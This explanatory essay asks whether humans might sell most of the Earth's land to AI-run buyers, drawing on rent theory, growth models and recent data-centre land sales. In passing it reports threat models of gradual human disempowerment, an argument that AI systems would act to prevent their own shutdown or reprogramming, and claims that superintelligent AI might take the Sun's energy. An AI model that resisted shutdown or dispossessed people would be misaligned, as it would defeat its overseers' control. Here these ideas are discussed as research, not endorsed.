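# Would humans sell the Earth to AI? Rising land rents, voluntary sale and the ways to prevent it

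## What would it mean for humans to lose the Earth by selling it?

Humans could lose the Earth to artificial intelligence through ordinary property sales, without the force or deception that such scenarios usually involve. AI systems, or companies run by them, could come to earn far more from land, energy and well-placed sites than people can. They could then offer prices that human owners are glad to accept. After many decades of such sales, people could own and live on only a very small part of the Earth. The question involves land economics, property law and recent writing about "gradual disempowerment", the idea that humanity could lose its influence in small steps without any takeover.

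Suppose a family owns one acre, with a house and a vegetable garden, half a mile from a high-voltage power line. A neighbouring farmer would pay $1,000 a year to use the bare ground. An AI-run company, in which software makes the business decisions, wants the acre for servers, batteries and solar panels. It expects to earn $50,000 a year from the site after paying for the equipment and everything else it would bring there. These figures are invented, and only the gap between them matters.

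### Rent, price and what counts as land

Economists use "rent" to mean what the use of land or another fixed resource earns per year, beyond the cost of anything built on it. The acre's rent is $1,000 when the farmer uses it and $50,000 when the company does. Much of the difference is location rent, the part due to where a site lies. The same company might pay almost nothing for an otherwise identical acre forty miles from the grid.

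The land price is what a buyer pays once for ownership, roughly the expected future rents discounted to today. If a yearly rent R continues forever and buyers discount the future at a yearly rate r, the price is R/r. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the farm rent gives a price of $20,000 and the company's rent a price of $1 million. If buyers expect the rent to grow at a yearly rate g, lower than r, the price becomes R/(r − g). Expected growth of 3 per cent would raise the price of the farm acre from $20,000 to $50,000 before its rent had risen, so owners can receive large offers well before any AI company has a use for the land.

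People stand to lose the human preserve, meaning the land, energy and living environment on Earth that humans still own and use. Ownership and use can be separated. If a company buys an acre and people own the company's shares, humans arguably still own the acre, but nobody can live or grow food on it. If the company instead lets the family living there stay as tenants, people still use the land, but only for as long as the company renews the lease.

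Energy belongs in the definition because economists have long used "land" to mean much more than soil. Alfred Marshall argued in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that people can make more of most useful things when demand rises, but that nature supplies others in a fixed quantity, whatever their price. He counted sunshine, rain, winds and waterfalls among the latter, along with the ground itself, and defined land to include water, air, light and heat. He described the sun, wind and rain that fall on a field as "an annuity fixed by nature for each plot of land", which the plot's owner receives along with its space and its position relative to everything else.

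In this sense, land includes a windy ridge, a dam site and a patch of sunny desert. Higher prices lead manufacturers to make more servers but can't create more land, so extra demand for land raises rents. Marshall himself called the distinction loose, because generations of farmers had made much of the soil in old countries what it was. The distinction is even looser for location, because a new power line can make remote land well connected even though distances are fixed. Much of the dispute over AI demand is about how far such construction can hold rents down.

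### Four ways to lose an acre

The family could lose its acre through expropriation, a voluntary sale, a forced sale or, if it were renting, a rent it could no longer pay. These are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

Expropriation is the taking of property without the owner's consent. A government that forces the family to give up the acre for a data centre has expropriated it, however much it pays them.

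In a voluntary sale the family could have stayed on the same terms as before and preferred the million dollars.

A family forced to sell by tax or debt signs the same papers as a willing seller and receives the market price, but it sells because it cannot afford to stay. Suppose the county taxes land at 2 per cent of its value each year. If an acre rises in value from $20,000 to $1 million, the annual tax rises from $400 to $20,000. A family whose income has not risen may then have to sell, even if no offer would have persuaded it to.

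People who own no land can't refuse to sell it, but they can still be priced out. For example, a landlord may sell their building or double their rent, or a household in a distant city may pay more for bread because solar panels now cover the wheat fields.

One owner's voluntary sale can lead to the other kinds of loss. When a family sells its land for a million dollars, the assessor has a new sale price to use in valuing the neighbours' land, and local tenants have one less place to rent. The remedies can also conflict. Strong constitutional protection for property guards against expropriation but, if anything, encourages voluntary sale, because a secure title is worth more to a buyer. A guaranteed income would help tenants and households buying bread, but it would not stop any owner from selling. A law that directly prevents voluntary sale has to limit the right to sell, so it takes away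 part of that right from the owners whose land it is meant to keep in human hands.

### Who has raised the worry

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing this in the research literature. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people's work and participation, and that they would serve people less well as AI replaced both. It distinguishes two economic outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay well off in absolute terms, through capital ownership or state transfers, while a growing share of economic activity does not involve them. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich by economic measures.

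In the absolute version, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while total output grows. They add that if AI systems can use these resources more efficiently, there will be economic pressure to move them away from human uses. The passage is short and hedged, and it does not estimate how far prices would rise. It also describes the position of someone who has to buy. The family on the acre already owns land, so higher prices would make them richer, at least until the tax bill arrives. Owners would experience the pressure to reallocate as good offers for their land, and the paper does not discuss how they would respond.

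David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, developed the idea further in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 21 August 2025. Duvenaud expects the early period to be pleasant, with most goods and services getting cheaper and people living comfortably beside a growing machine economy. He thinks the danger comes later, when the economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short again. He says this could be land or power, but has no strong view on which. Wiblin said people could then be edged out in terms of "literally surface area of the Earth", because each square kilometre kept for houses and food would mean giving up more and more machine output, and some people's incomes would not keep up.

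Duvenaud imagines that he and his family have opted out of the economy and live in great comfort on one acre or in one large apartment. The government or others in the economy begin to see this as "criminally decadent", because ten or a hundred people are using an acre, with its energy and sunshine, that could run perhaps millions of simulated beings whom others judge more deserving.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin doubted that it would come to this. He said that by then people would surely have some agreement reserving part of the Earth for them, and that AI systems would have so many resources in space that half the Earth's surface would be negligible by comparison. Duvenaud answered that land and property taxes already work the way he fears, since people defend them for pushing older owners out of houses bigger than they need. He also asked who would sign the agreement. A monkey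 in a jungle beside a growing city may be safe if one government decides to protect the forest. But if the city grows piecemeal, somebody eventually lives next door and wants that bit of jungle, even if the city as a whole could do without it.

The second answer seems stronger, and it also applies to sales. Even though space has far more room and energy, a firm whose servers already stand next to the family's land may still bid high for it. A sale also needs only one owner and one buyer, whereas a treaty has to bind everyone.

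Still, neither source is mainly about willing sale, and neither describes an owner who sells simply because they like the price. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who are outbid. The family in Duvenaud's scenario is happy where it is, but is threatened by taxes, public contempt and a state that may stop respecting its property title.

### Who the buyer could be

The buyer needs no new legal status. Companies hold title to land today, and a company can leave the choice of sites and the size of its bids to software while remaining, in law, an ordinary purchaser. AI systems themselves are property, and the companies that own them collect whatever they earn. As long as people own those companies, part of the gain from the family's acre flows back to human shareholders. Duvenaud thinks this protection is weaker than it looks, and offers the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution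 as a warning: it owned the land and had the political connections, and mostly missed the new wealth anyway. (The comparison cuts both ways for anyone who hopes that holding on to land would be enough.)

AI systems might also come to own land in their own name. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that, to protect humans, sufficiently capable AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations do. They argue that under present law, a company will want to shut down or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from the company's, and the system will want to prevent that, so each side does best by striking first.

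A draft of the article illustrates this with made-up numbers. If both sides attack, each ends up with 1,000. If neither attacks, each has 3,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Enforceable contracts also let the two sides make repeated small trades, each worth 3 to both of them. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs and left out discounting, so the model shows how trade could keep the peace but not how likely it is to do so. The Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds that growth might suffer if AI systems have no right to their earnings, since economies built on unfree labour have done worse than free ones.

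Land fits poorly into the safety argument. The draft notes that AI systems could have reason to trade with people for resources alone, whatever human labour is worth, but only until the resources have changed hands. After that, peace depends on people still having labour to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they may have it for a long time, even if AI systems are better at every task, because a system short of computer chips could gain by paying people to do its less valuable jobs. They concede that this fails if the scarce input is something people also need to stay alive, such as energy. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, names land and energy as the likely constraints in the long run. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* concluded that if AI systems outcompete people on everything, including the cost of staying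 alive, only benevolence would save anyone. If that is right, selling land keeps the peace for a while but uses up what people have to trade.

Laws that bar AI systems from owning property would close this route and leave the corporate one open.

### The argument in four conditions

For voluntary sale to cost people most of the Earth, four things have to be true. Later sections test them.

1. Rents rise a great deal. AI demand has to lift what land can earn far above what people can earn from it or afford to pay for it, and over much of the planet, not only beside power stations.
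2. Owners prefer the money. Every owner has a reservation price, the lowest price at which he or she would sell, and the offers have to exceed it for most owners or for their heirs.
3. Sold land does not come back. AI-run buyers rarely resell to people, go bankrupt or let leases lapse, and people rarely buy land back.
4. No institution stops the sales. Law, trusts, collective owners and governments either permit the transfers or give way once the price is high enough.

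If rents soar and people keep their land, they will be the landlords of an enormously valuable planet. If they sell and no land comes back, even slow sales will eventually transfer most of it. If people sell 1 per cent of their remaining land each year, half of it is gone in 69 years and nearly two thirds in a century. If 1 per cent of the land in AI hands also returns to people each year, the human share falls towards a half and levels off. Without such returns, refusals are less durable than sales, because a family that turns down every offer for three generations can still sell in the fourth.

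## Would AI demand raise rents on Earth?

AI demand would almost certainly raise rents at some well-placed sites, and data-centre builders already pay far more than farmers do for land near power lines. For people to sell most of the Earth to AI, rents would have to rise more than human incomes across most of the planet. Whether they would depends mainly on how much the AI economy grows and how easily it can manage with little land.

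### Ricardo's three fields

The standard theory of rent dates back to David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817. Ricardo counted only the payment for bare land as rent, and asked what makes it rise or fall.

Ricardo imagined three grades of land. With the same labour and capital, the best yields 100 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels), the middling 90 and the worst 80. While a young country needs only the best land and has plenty of it, nobody pays rent, because a farmer can take another field for free. Once the population grows enough to need the middling land, a farmer can get 90 quarters there rent-free, so he will pay up to 10 quarters in rent for a field that yields 100. When farmers start using the worst land, the rent of a middling field rises from nothing to 10 quarters and the rent of the best from 10 to 20, although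 neither field yields more than before.

A site's rent is therefore its advantage over the worst site that people still need to use. Ricardo argued that high food prices cause high rents, not the reverse. He wrote that "a rent is paid because corn is high", and corn is high because farmers have to grow some of it on poor soil. He added that if landlords gave up all their rent, corn would cost just as much and their tenants would keep the money.

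The same reasoning applies to the family's acre half a mile from the power line. If connecting a remote acre to the grid costs $10,000 a year, spread over the life of the line, no company will pay more than $10,000 a year extra for the family's acre. Construction limits location rent this way as long as remote land is left to connect.

AI could also push rents down, at least at first. If farmers learn to grow the same amount of corn on the two better grades of land alone, the rent of the best land drops from 20 quarters to 10 and the rent of the middling land disappears. One of Ricardo's examples of such an improvement was growing turnips to feed sheep, which then no longer need their own pasture. He expected rents to recover only after a considerable period, once cheaper food had led to a larger population that needed the poor land again. The recovery could come much sooner with AI, because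 AI systems could multiply as fast as factories make hardware, while human populations take decades to double.

### Output with a fixed amount of land

Barnett's January 2025 essay for Epoch AI puts fixed land into a standard equation for the output of a whole economy:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The three exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling every input would double output. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, so each new AI system adds to L. If labour and capital grow while land stays the same, each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

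Barnett uses the equation to work out wages, but it also gives rents. In a competitive market, an acre's rent equals the output that one more acre would add, which here is c · Y/W. If c is 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a hundredfold with no new technology, output and rent per acre each rise 63-fold, while the wage falls by 37 per cent. A worker who could rent an acre for a year with one month's pay before this growth would need more than eight years' pay after it.

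Most land that can grow crops can also hold computer hardware, so Barnett argues that a large enough AI population "could push up the price of land" until some people's wages would not buy enough food.

Barnett does not expect this to happen soon. While technology improves quickly, a rising A can more than make up for scarce land, and he thinks wages may keep growing for many years after AGI arrives. But physical limits must eventually constrain innovation. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. The equation supports the direction of these forecasts, but the probabilities are his own judgement.

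In this model, better technology (a rise in A) keeps wages up and increases land rents in the same proportion as output. During years of rapid innovation, the family on the acre could therefore receive very large offers long before anyone's wages fell.

### How closely rent follows output

Barnett's equation makes the strong assumption that the share of income that goes to land, c, stays the same however large the economy becomes. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between land and other inputs. As the economy grows, land's share falls if other inputs replace land more easily than this, and rises if they replace it less easily.

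A more general equation allows for all of these cases. Let Z stand for everything that investors can produce more of, such as robots, servers and buildings, let s be the elasticity of substitution between Z and land, and let α be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much land matters:

Y = A · [α · W^((s−1)/s) + (1−α) · Z^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The output added by one more acre, and so the rent R, is

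R = α · A^((s−1)/s) · (Y/W)^(1/s)

If technology stays the same, rent per acre is proportional to (Y/W)^(1/s). The table applies this formula to an economy where output rises a hundredfold and land initially earns 5 per cent of income, a share chosen only for illustration.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Rent per acre after output rises 100-fold | Land's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
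| 0.5 | Output can't rise this far; it stops short of 20 times its starting level | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 100 times as high | 5% |
| 2 | 10 times as high | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 times as high | 0.13% |

Growth stalls when s is below 1 because robots cannot make up for a lack of land. Each additional robot has less land to work with and eventually adds almost nothing to output, while landowners collect nearly all of the income. Growth can continue only if technology lets one acre replace several. By the time output in the first row is close to its limit, the rent of an acre has risen almost 400-fold, so a stalled economy would still be very bad for tenants.

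At an elasticity of 2, whether people can still afford land depends largely on their own incomes. If output rises a hundredfold and human incomes keep pace, a tenfold rise in rent leaves land more affordable than it is today. The same rise would ruin somebody whose wage or pension had not increased. The danger from rising rents therefore depends partly on who owns the AI companies and how governments tax them.

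The formula also assumes that growth comes from more or better robots. If output instead rises a hundredfold because every input, including land, becomes a hundred times as productive, rent rises a hundredfold whatever s is, so an elasticity of 2 offers much less protection against higher rents.

### What the evidence says about substitution

Weil and Wilde, in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, a draft of a 2009 paper, cite an estimate of 2.02 for s that William Nordhaus and James Tobin made from American data for 1909 to 1958. Their own method compares countries. If s is above 1, land and other natural resources should take a smaller share of income in richer countries, and they calculate s from how steeply the share falls. They ran the calculation in six ways, with around 50 countries in each. Four versions put s between 1.7 and 2.6, and the other two had margins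 of error too wide to be useful. They conclude that s is above 1 and perhaps around 2.

Wilde (2012), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?*, found an elasticity significantly below 1 for pre-industrial England. He used the timing of plague epidemics, which killed workers but left the land as it was. By the formula, a plague that kills a third of the workforce should lower rents relative to wages by 18 per cent if s is 2, and by 56 per cent if s is 0.5. Wilde also found that denser populations led to more land-saving innovation, which may be one reason why modern estimates are higher.

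Farming shows how far substitution can go. *The Macroeconomics of Intensive Agriculture* (2022) compares countries at different stages of development and finds that the quantity of capital rises about five-hundredfold relative to labour, and the quantity of fertiliser, pesticide and similar inputs about a thousandfold. Such inputs account for almost none of the value of farm output in the poorest country and around 40 per cent in the richest. But these ratios are relative to labour, so they partly reflect machines replacing farm workers rather than land.

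An elasticity of 2 may be too optimistic for the Earth as a whole. A rich country can import grain and timber, so its economy seems to need little land when it is using land elsewhere. Weil and Wilde acknowledge that crowding might hurt the world even where it doesn't hurt a single trading country, but they don't examine that possibility. Their estimates also rely on resource shares that cover farmland, pasture and minerals but not city land, where much location rent arises.

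The long fall in land's share of income is consistent with the higher estimates. Weil and Wilde note that natural resources take about 30 per cent of income in many developing countries, and far less in rich ones. England's history fits this pattern. *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008* (Clark, 2010) found that real wages have grown faster than output per person since the Industrial Revolution, and that until recently unskilled workers gained the most from modern growth. If wages grow faster than output, the combined share of land and capital must fall. The fall was not steady, though, as *Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (Clark, 2002) found that income shifted rapidly from wages to landowners around 1600 and again around 1800.

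Madsen and Strulik (2020), in *Technological Change and Inequality in the Very Long Run*, offer an explanation for the eventual turn in workers' favour. In their model, better farming lets the population grow, more workers compete for the same land, and rents rise relative to wages. This continues until families start having fewer children and educating them more. If s is above 1, rents then fall relative to wages. They measured farming knowledge in Britain between 1525 and 1895 by the number of new books on the subject, and found that progress raised rents relative to wages. Patent data for 1800 to 1980 suggest that the effect reversed around the time birth rates fell.

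That is a poor precedent for AI. In this account, workers did better because their population stopped growing, whereas companies will keep copying AI systems as long as another copy earns more than it costs to run.

Madsen and Strulik also point out that land's share of income can shrink while rents rise relative to wages. If s is 2 and a hundred times as many workers share the same land, the ratio of land income to total wages falls to a tenth of its former level, but renting an acre takes ten times as many hours of work. Land would look less important in national statistics even as it became harder to afford for anyone competing with AI systems for wages.

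Land's share of wealth can also be large when its share of income is small. ALAI's *Land and the rentier economy* cites the geographer Brett Christophers's calculation that land made up about £5 trillion of Britain's £9.8 trillion of national wealth. Land does not wear out as machines do, and low interest rates raise the present value of rents far in the future.

### What a hectare of sunlight could earn

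Estimates of s come from economies in which people did the work and bought the goods. For an AI economy whose main demand is for electricity, looking directly at one use of land helps.

A sunny hectare (about two and a half acres) receives around 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons. Panels that cover half the ground and turn 20 per cent of the light that hits them into electricity produce an average of 200 kilowatts, or about 1.75 gigawatt-hours a year. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity sells for a little over $50,000.

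American cropland rents for very roughly $400 per hectare per year. Solar developers often pay landowners between about $1,200 and $5,000, so they can already outbid farmers wherever they can get a grid connection. Landowners still receive only a small part of the $50,000.

The rest pays for the panels. This solar farm would have a peak output of about one megawatt. Suppose it costs $600,000 to build, which is cheap by today's standards, lasts 30 years and has to earn 5 per cent. Building it then costs the equivalent of $39,000 a year, and upkeep might add $8,000, which leaves about $5,500 for the land. If it cost $1 million to build, selling electricity at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour would not cover the cost of the plant.

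Now suppose robots can build and maintain the same solar farm for a tenth of the cost. The yearly cost falls to about $4,700. If electricity still sells for 3 cents, nearly $48,000 a year is left for the landowner, about 120 times what a farmer would pay.

Electricity probably would not still sell for 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, at least at first. While sunny land is plentiful, owners of unused desert can also put up cheap panels and undercut existing sellers, until the price falls to little more than the cost of the panels, or about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buyers of electricity then get the benefit of cheap robots, and ordinary desert earns almost no rent. As with Ricardo's fields, the land earns a high rent only once demand has used up the good sites.

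That would take enormous demand. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and solar farms like this one could supply all of it from about 180,000 square kilometres, or 0.12 per cent of the Earth's land. Generating a hundred times as much would take about 12 per cent of the land, roughly twice the area of the Sahara. Generating 800 times as much would take nearly all of the land, even if all of it were as sunny as Arizona.

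At the growth rates people are used to, electricity use would take a long time to reach these levels. But if AI systems doubled it every year, it would pass the hundredfold mark in seven years and the 800-fold mark in ten.

Substitution also becomes much harder once panels cover the ground. Even perfect panels that collected all the sunlight falling on the hectare could produce at most ten times as much electricity as the solar farm in the example. Beyond that, extra panels add nothing, which is what an elasticity near zero means. Nuclear power could reduce the need for land, since a reactor site can produce ten or more times as much electricity per hectare as this solar farm. More efficient computers would also help, unless cheaper computing led companies to use so much more of it that they needed just as much power.

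Solar power alone would not earn the company in the opening example the $50,000 a year it expected from the family's acre. Even if the panels were free, the company would have to sell the electricity for about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour to earn that much. Most of the acre's value to the company would have to come from its location.

### Why the rise could stay local

High rents might be confined to a few places. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines in detail an economy where "ems", software emulations of human brains, take over most jobs. The ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities, and humans live comfortably on the margins of em society.

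Ems crowd together mostly because they run so fast. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain experiences every delay as a thousand times longer. Light travels only 30 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond, so Hanson calculates that two such ems have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Moving goods across a city seems very slow to them, so they make things nearby. City centres fill with tall, tightly packed hardware, and cooling pipes take up about half of a city's volume.

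Land in the middle of such a city could be extremely expensive while rents a few hundred kilometres away barely changed. Present AI systems are not brain emulations, and software that answers questions or writes reports can tolerate more distance. But any AI systems that have to exchange signals quickly would still tend to cluster in a few places.

Dense cities need a lot of electricity, however, and much of it might come from land outside them. Hanson expects em hardware to become much more energy-efficient than human brains at the same speed, but he also expects the economy to double in less than a month and the whole em era to last only a year or two. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply output about 4,000 times. At an elasticity of 2 and with unchanged technology, average rents would then be 64 times as high. If nearly all of that increase went to city centres, people elsewhere could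 keep their land. But the comfortable margins might not last long if the cities needed even a modest part of the countryside for power.

A different argument against a general rise is that people may spend so much on cheap new goods that they have less to spend on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a September 2026 preprint, works this out in a model with three goods: an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a basic resource that people either consume directly or use to make the automated good. If everyone values land and the basic resource in the same proportions, then

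p · S = (β/γ) · (M − q · X)

On the left, p is the rent of a unit of land and S is the fixed amount of land, so p · S is total rent. M is the economy's total stock of the basic resource, q is the amount needed to make one unit of the automated good, and X is how many units people buy. The numbers β and γ measure how much people value land and the basic resource. Automation lowers q, but total rent rises only if q · X, total real spending on automated goods, falls.

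For example, let M be 100 and let β equal γ. If producing automated goods uses 40 units of the basic resource, total rent is 60. If automation then makes these goods much cheaper but people buy only slightly more of them, so that production uses 10 units, rent rises to 90. If people instead buy so much more that production uses 70 units, rent falls to 30. Song shows that the outcome depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more of the automated good. In simulations where rent could not go above 10, it rose by 7.1 when people lost interest quickly and fell by 3.7 when they kept wanting more.

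The identity is easy to check, because people with these preferences always split their remaining spending between land and the basic resource in the ratio of β to γ, and they have M − q · X of the resource left to consume. The rest of the preprint needs more caution, because it is unreviewed and its proofs have not yet had a final manual check. It also discloses extensive use of generative AI, including for algebraic derivations.

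A more serious limitation here is that the model holds M fixed, so it leaves out economic growth. Total rent can never exceed (β/γ) · M, which is 100 in the example, however productive automation becomes. If AI systems also made the basic resource a hundred times more plentiful, and people spent the same share of it on automated goods, rent would rise a hundredfold. The model also has no AI buyers of land. Production uses only the basic resource, and people use land only for enjoyment. Song is right that cheaper goods do not automatically mean higher rents, but the result does not cover companies that want land for servers and solar panels.

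A more relevant part of Song's preprint compares two economies with a limited supply of computing hardware. In one, better technology gets more out of each computer while demand for the final product stays the same, and the total rent of the hardware falls from 64 to almost zero. In the other, hardware sets a hard limit on output, demand stays high enough to reach that limit, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. Land rents could also rise or fall. The fixed supply of land makes high rents possible, but they last only if demand keeps growing faster than technology reduces the land needed to meet it.

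### Energy and materials from space

Energy and materials from space would put a ceiling on some Earth rents. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and the January 2025 forum post *on eating the sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. No company would pay more for the sunlight on a hectare than it would cost to collect the same energy in orbit and use it there or send it down, and metals from asteroids would limit mining rents in the same way. But the ceiling could be very high. If energy from orbit cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hectare with robot-built panels could still earn its owner nearly $48,000 a year. Energy from orbit would have to cost about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour to keep the hectare's rent down to the $400 a farmer pays. Supply from space would also do less to limit location rent, and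 Hanson thinks the slowness of physical travel would strongly discourage fast ems from going to space.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that AI systems with the resources of space would hardly need the Earth's surface. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, attacked a similar claim in a September 2024 Twitter thread. He imagined AI systems that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce their income by about 0.000000045 per cent. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. In the same way, AI systems would give up the sunlight only if they cared about something on Earth that needs it.

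In a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and others thought that AI systems might care about humans at least a little. Barnett objected that the argument does not show that AI systems would take what they want rather than trade for it. He argued that people would resist being dispossessed and that fighting them would use up resources.

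If AI systems do trade, Yudkowsky's argument is still a reason to expect them to bid for land. A buyer with billions of times the Earth's energy supply could find a use for a little more, and would pay up to the cost of getting it elsewhere. The size of the solar system affects land rents mainly by affecting that cost.

Apart from any effect on rent, collectors in space could block sunlight before it reached anyone's land. Their owners would not need to buy the family's acre, or pay the family anything, unless the law gave landowners a right to the light.

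## What do data-centre land purchases show so far?

Companies that build data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems and other online services, have offered farmers ten or more times the usual price of farmland. Many owners have sold, but some have turned down millions of dollars. These purchases are evidence of demand for computing sites and of how owners respond to very high offers. They can't show how AI systems would behave as landowners, because today's buyers are companies that serve human customers.

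### What buyers have paid

| Place | Date | Acres | Price | Per acre | Earlier price or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leesburg, Virginia | November 2025 | 97 | $615 million | $6.3 million | $57 million in 2021 |
| Bristow, Virginia | October 2025 | 188 | $700 million | $3.7 million | $51.3 million for a 270-acre site that included it |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (largest sale by one farming family) | 2025–26 | 173 | $10.2 million | $59,000 | $590,000 official value |
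| Salem Township, Pennsylvania | Early 2026 | 1,700 | $586 million | $345,000 | No overall figure |

The two Virginia prices come from public filings, which CoStar News checked against its own data for *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges* (2025). Wisconsin Watch (2026) used county sale records. The Salem Township total comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Americans Striking It Rich in the Data-Center Buildout*. A local report, which Willis reposted in *Luzerne County Data Center Developer Pays $17.8 Million for Farm*, cites county assessment records and puts the Salem Township total at $580 million.

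In Virginia, companies that had bought the land a few years earlier made most of the gain. A moving firm assembled the Leesburg site during 2021 and sold it to an infrastructure investor for almost 11 times what it had paid. Amazon bought the Bristow land from a homebuilder, Stanley Martin, for nearly 20 times as much per acre as Stanley Martin had paid. The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025) puts the premium at 1,272 per cent, but it compares what Amazon paid for 70 per cent of the site with what Stanley Martin paid for all of it.

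Stanley Martin had planned 516 houses there. Another builder, Toll Brothers, planned about 1,300 apartments and townhouses on 108 acres in nearby Ashburn, then sold the land for $180 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. Neither sale evicted anyone, but together they removed sites for about 1,800 homes. In March 2026 the board of Fairfax County also agreed to sell 41.7 acres of county land to a data-centre developer for $166.8 million, or $4 million an acre.

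In Port Washington, a city of 13,000 north of Milwaukee, the developer Vantage bought directly from farmers and householders, and the average price per acre rose over time. In the last week of June 2025 it bought 618 acres for $18.6 million, or about $30,000 an acre, according to state records (The Daily Reporter, 2025). *Data center land buy-up tops 980 acres for $53.9M* (Ziehm) used the same records and found that the next 362 acres cost nearly $100,000 each. Developers have now spent at least $125 million on at least 1,500 acres. Later purchases may have included more houses, so the figures don't prove that holding out paid. Curtiss Smith, a crane operator who sold early, got $895,000 for a four-acre property valued at $258,000. When he heard what his neighbours had received, he wondered why he had signed so soon.

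The seventeenfold gain on the 173-acre farm is probably overstated because it is measured against the farm's official value of only $3,400 an acre. Wisconsin bases that value on what the land can earn from farming, not on what it would sell for.

The Salem Township owners bargained as a group. Jack Sordoni, a local land agent, brought together 96 families and found a buyer, the data-centre company QTS, which the investment firm Blackstone owns. In Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale*, Doyle Watts, who sold 23 acres, said he thought they got a better price by sticking together. Sordoni has since signed up nearly 200 more owners, with a combined 4,466 acres, for a project worth $1.4 billion, according to Times Leader's *Salem Twp. approves overlay district expansion*. That is about $313,000 an acre, slightly less than QTS paid, for more than twice as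 much land.

Buyers could probably pay much more for land. The $125 million spent on land for the Port Washington data centre is less than 1 per cent of the project's $15 billion cost. If Vantage had paid ten times as much, the land would still have cost less than the buildings and computers. At the low end, Meta paid roughly $20,000 an acre for 520 acres in a utility's former business park in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin. These prices therefore depend heavily on who is selling and how they bargain, and do not measure the most a site is worth to the buyer.

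### Refusals, and what happened around them

The best-known refusal is in Mason County, Kentucky, where an unnamed company approached dozens of landowners in spring 2025. Ida Huddleston, who is 82, turned down $60,000 an acre for her 71 acres. Her daughter, Delsia Bare, turned down $48,000 an acre for 463 acres (LEX 18, *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues*). The two offers totalled more than $26 million for just under half of the family's 1,200 acres. Farmland in the county sells for about $6,000 an acre. Fortune (2026) reports that Bare had briefly signed a contract to sell.

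A neighbouring father and son, Timothy and Andy Grosser, rejected nearly $8 million for their cattle farm. Other neighbours agreed to sell, and News From The States reported that some had signed purchase options, contracts that let a buyer purchase the land later, on agreed terms.

The developer then redrew its plans around the willing sellers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land*. The county rezoned 28 properties in May 2026 (Snyder, 2026, *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction*). On 13 October, county officials approved an agreement with the buyer, by then known to be a subsidiary of Meta. WVXU's *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (2026) puts the site at roughly 2,900 acres, up from about 2,080 in an earlier application. The project therefore grew by about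 40 per cent, although owners of more than 500 acres had refused to sell.

Huddleston and Bare kept their farms, but they will probably have a 2.2-gigawatt data centre next door. Their refusal to sell could not stop the project because Meta could buy other land.

Residents of Meadowland Village, a mobile-home park on the site, rent their plots, so they could not refuse to sell. Somebody else agreed to a price, and the residents have to leave by 29 January 2027. LEX 18's *Residents at Meadowland Village face displacement* reports that they were offered $20,000 each to relocate, later raised to $50,000, but have to move before they receive the money. Jason Giles, who chairs a local homelessness coalition, expects about a third of them to have real difficulty finding somewhere else to live.

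The Mason County deal also shows that legal title can mean little. Under its bond arrangement, the county will hold the deed to the project, while Meta will pay its costs and use it.

Not every completed sale was a free choice either. The Ozaukee Press' *Abandoned homes tell the tale of an advancing leviathan* describes Port Washington owners who could accept a generous offer, live beside an enormous building site, or face eminent domain (expropriation with compensation). Jacobs' *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land* reports that some Mason County owners say their local utility raised the possibility of eminent domain after they refused to sell. An owner who sells under that threat is a poor example of someone who simply preferred the money.

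### Why nobody knows the refusal rate

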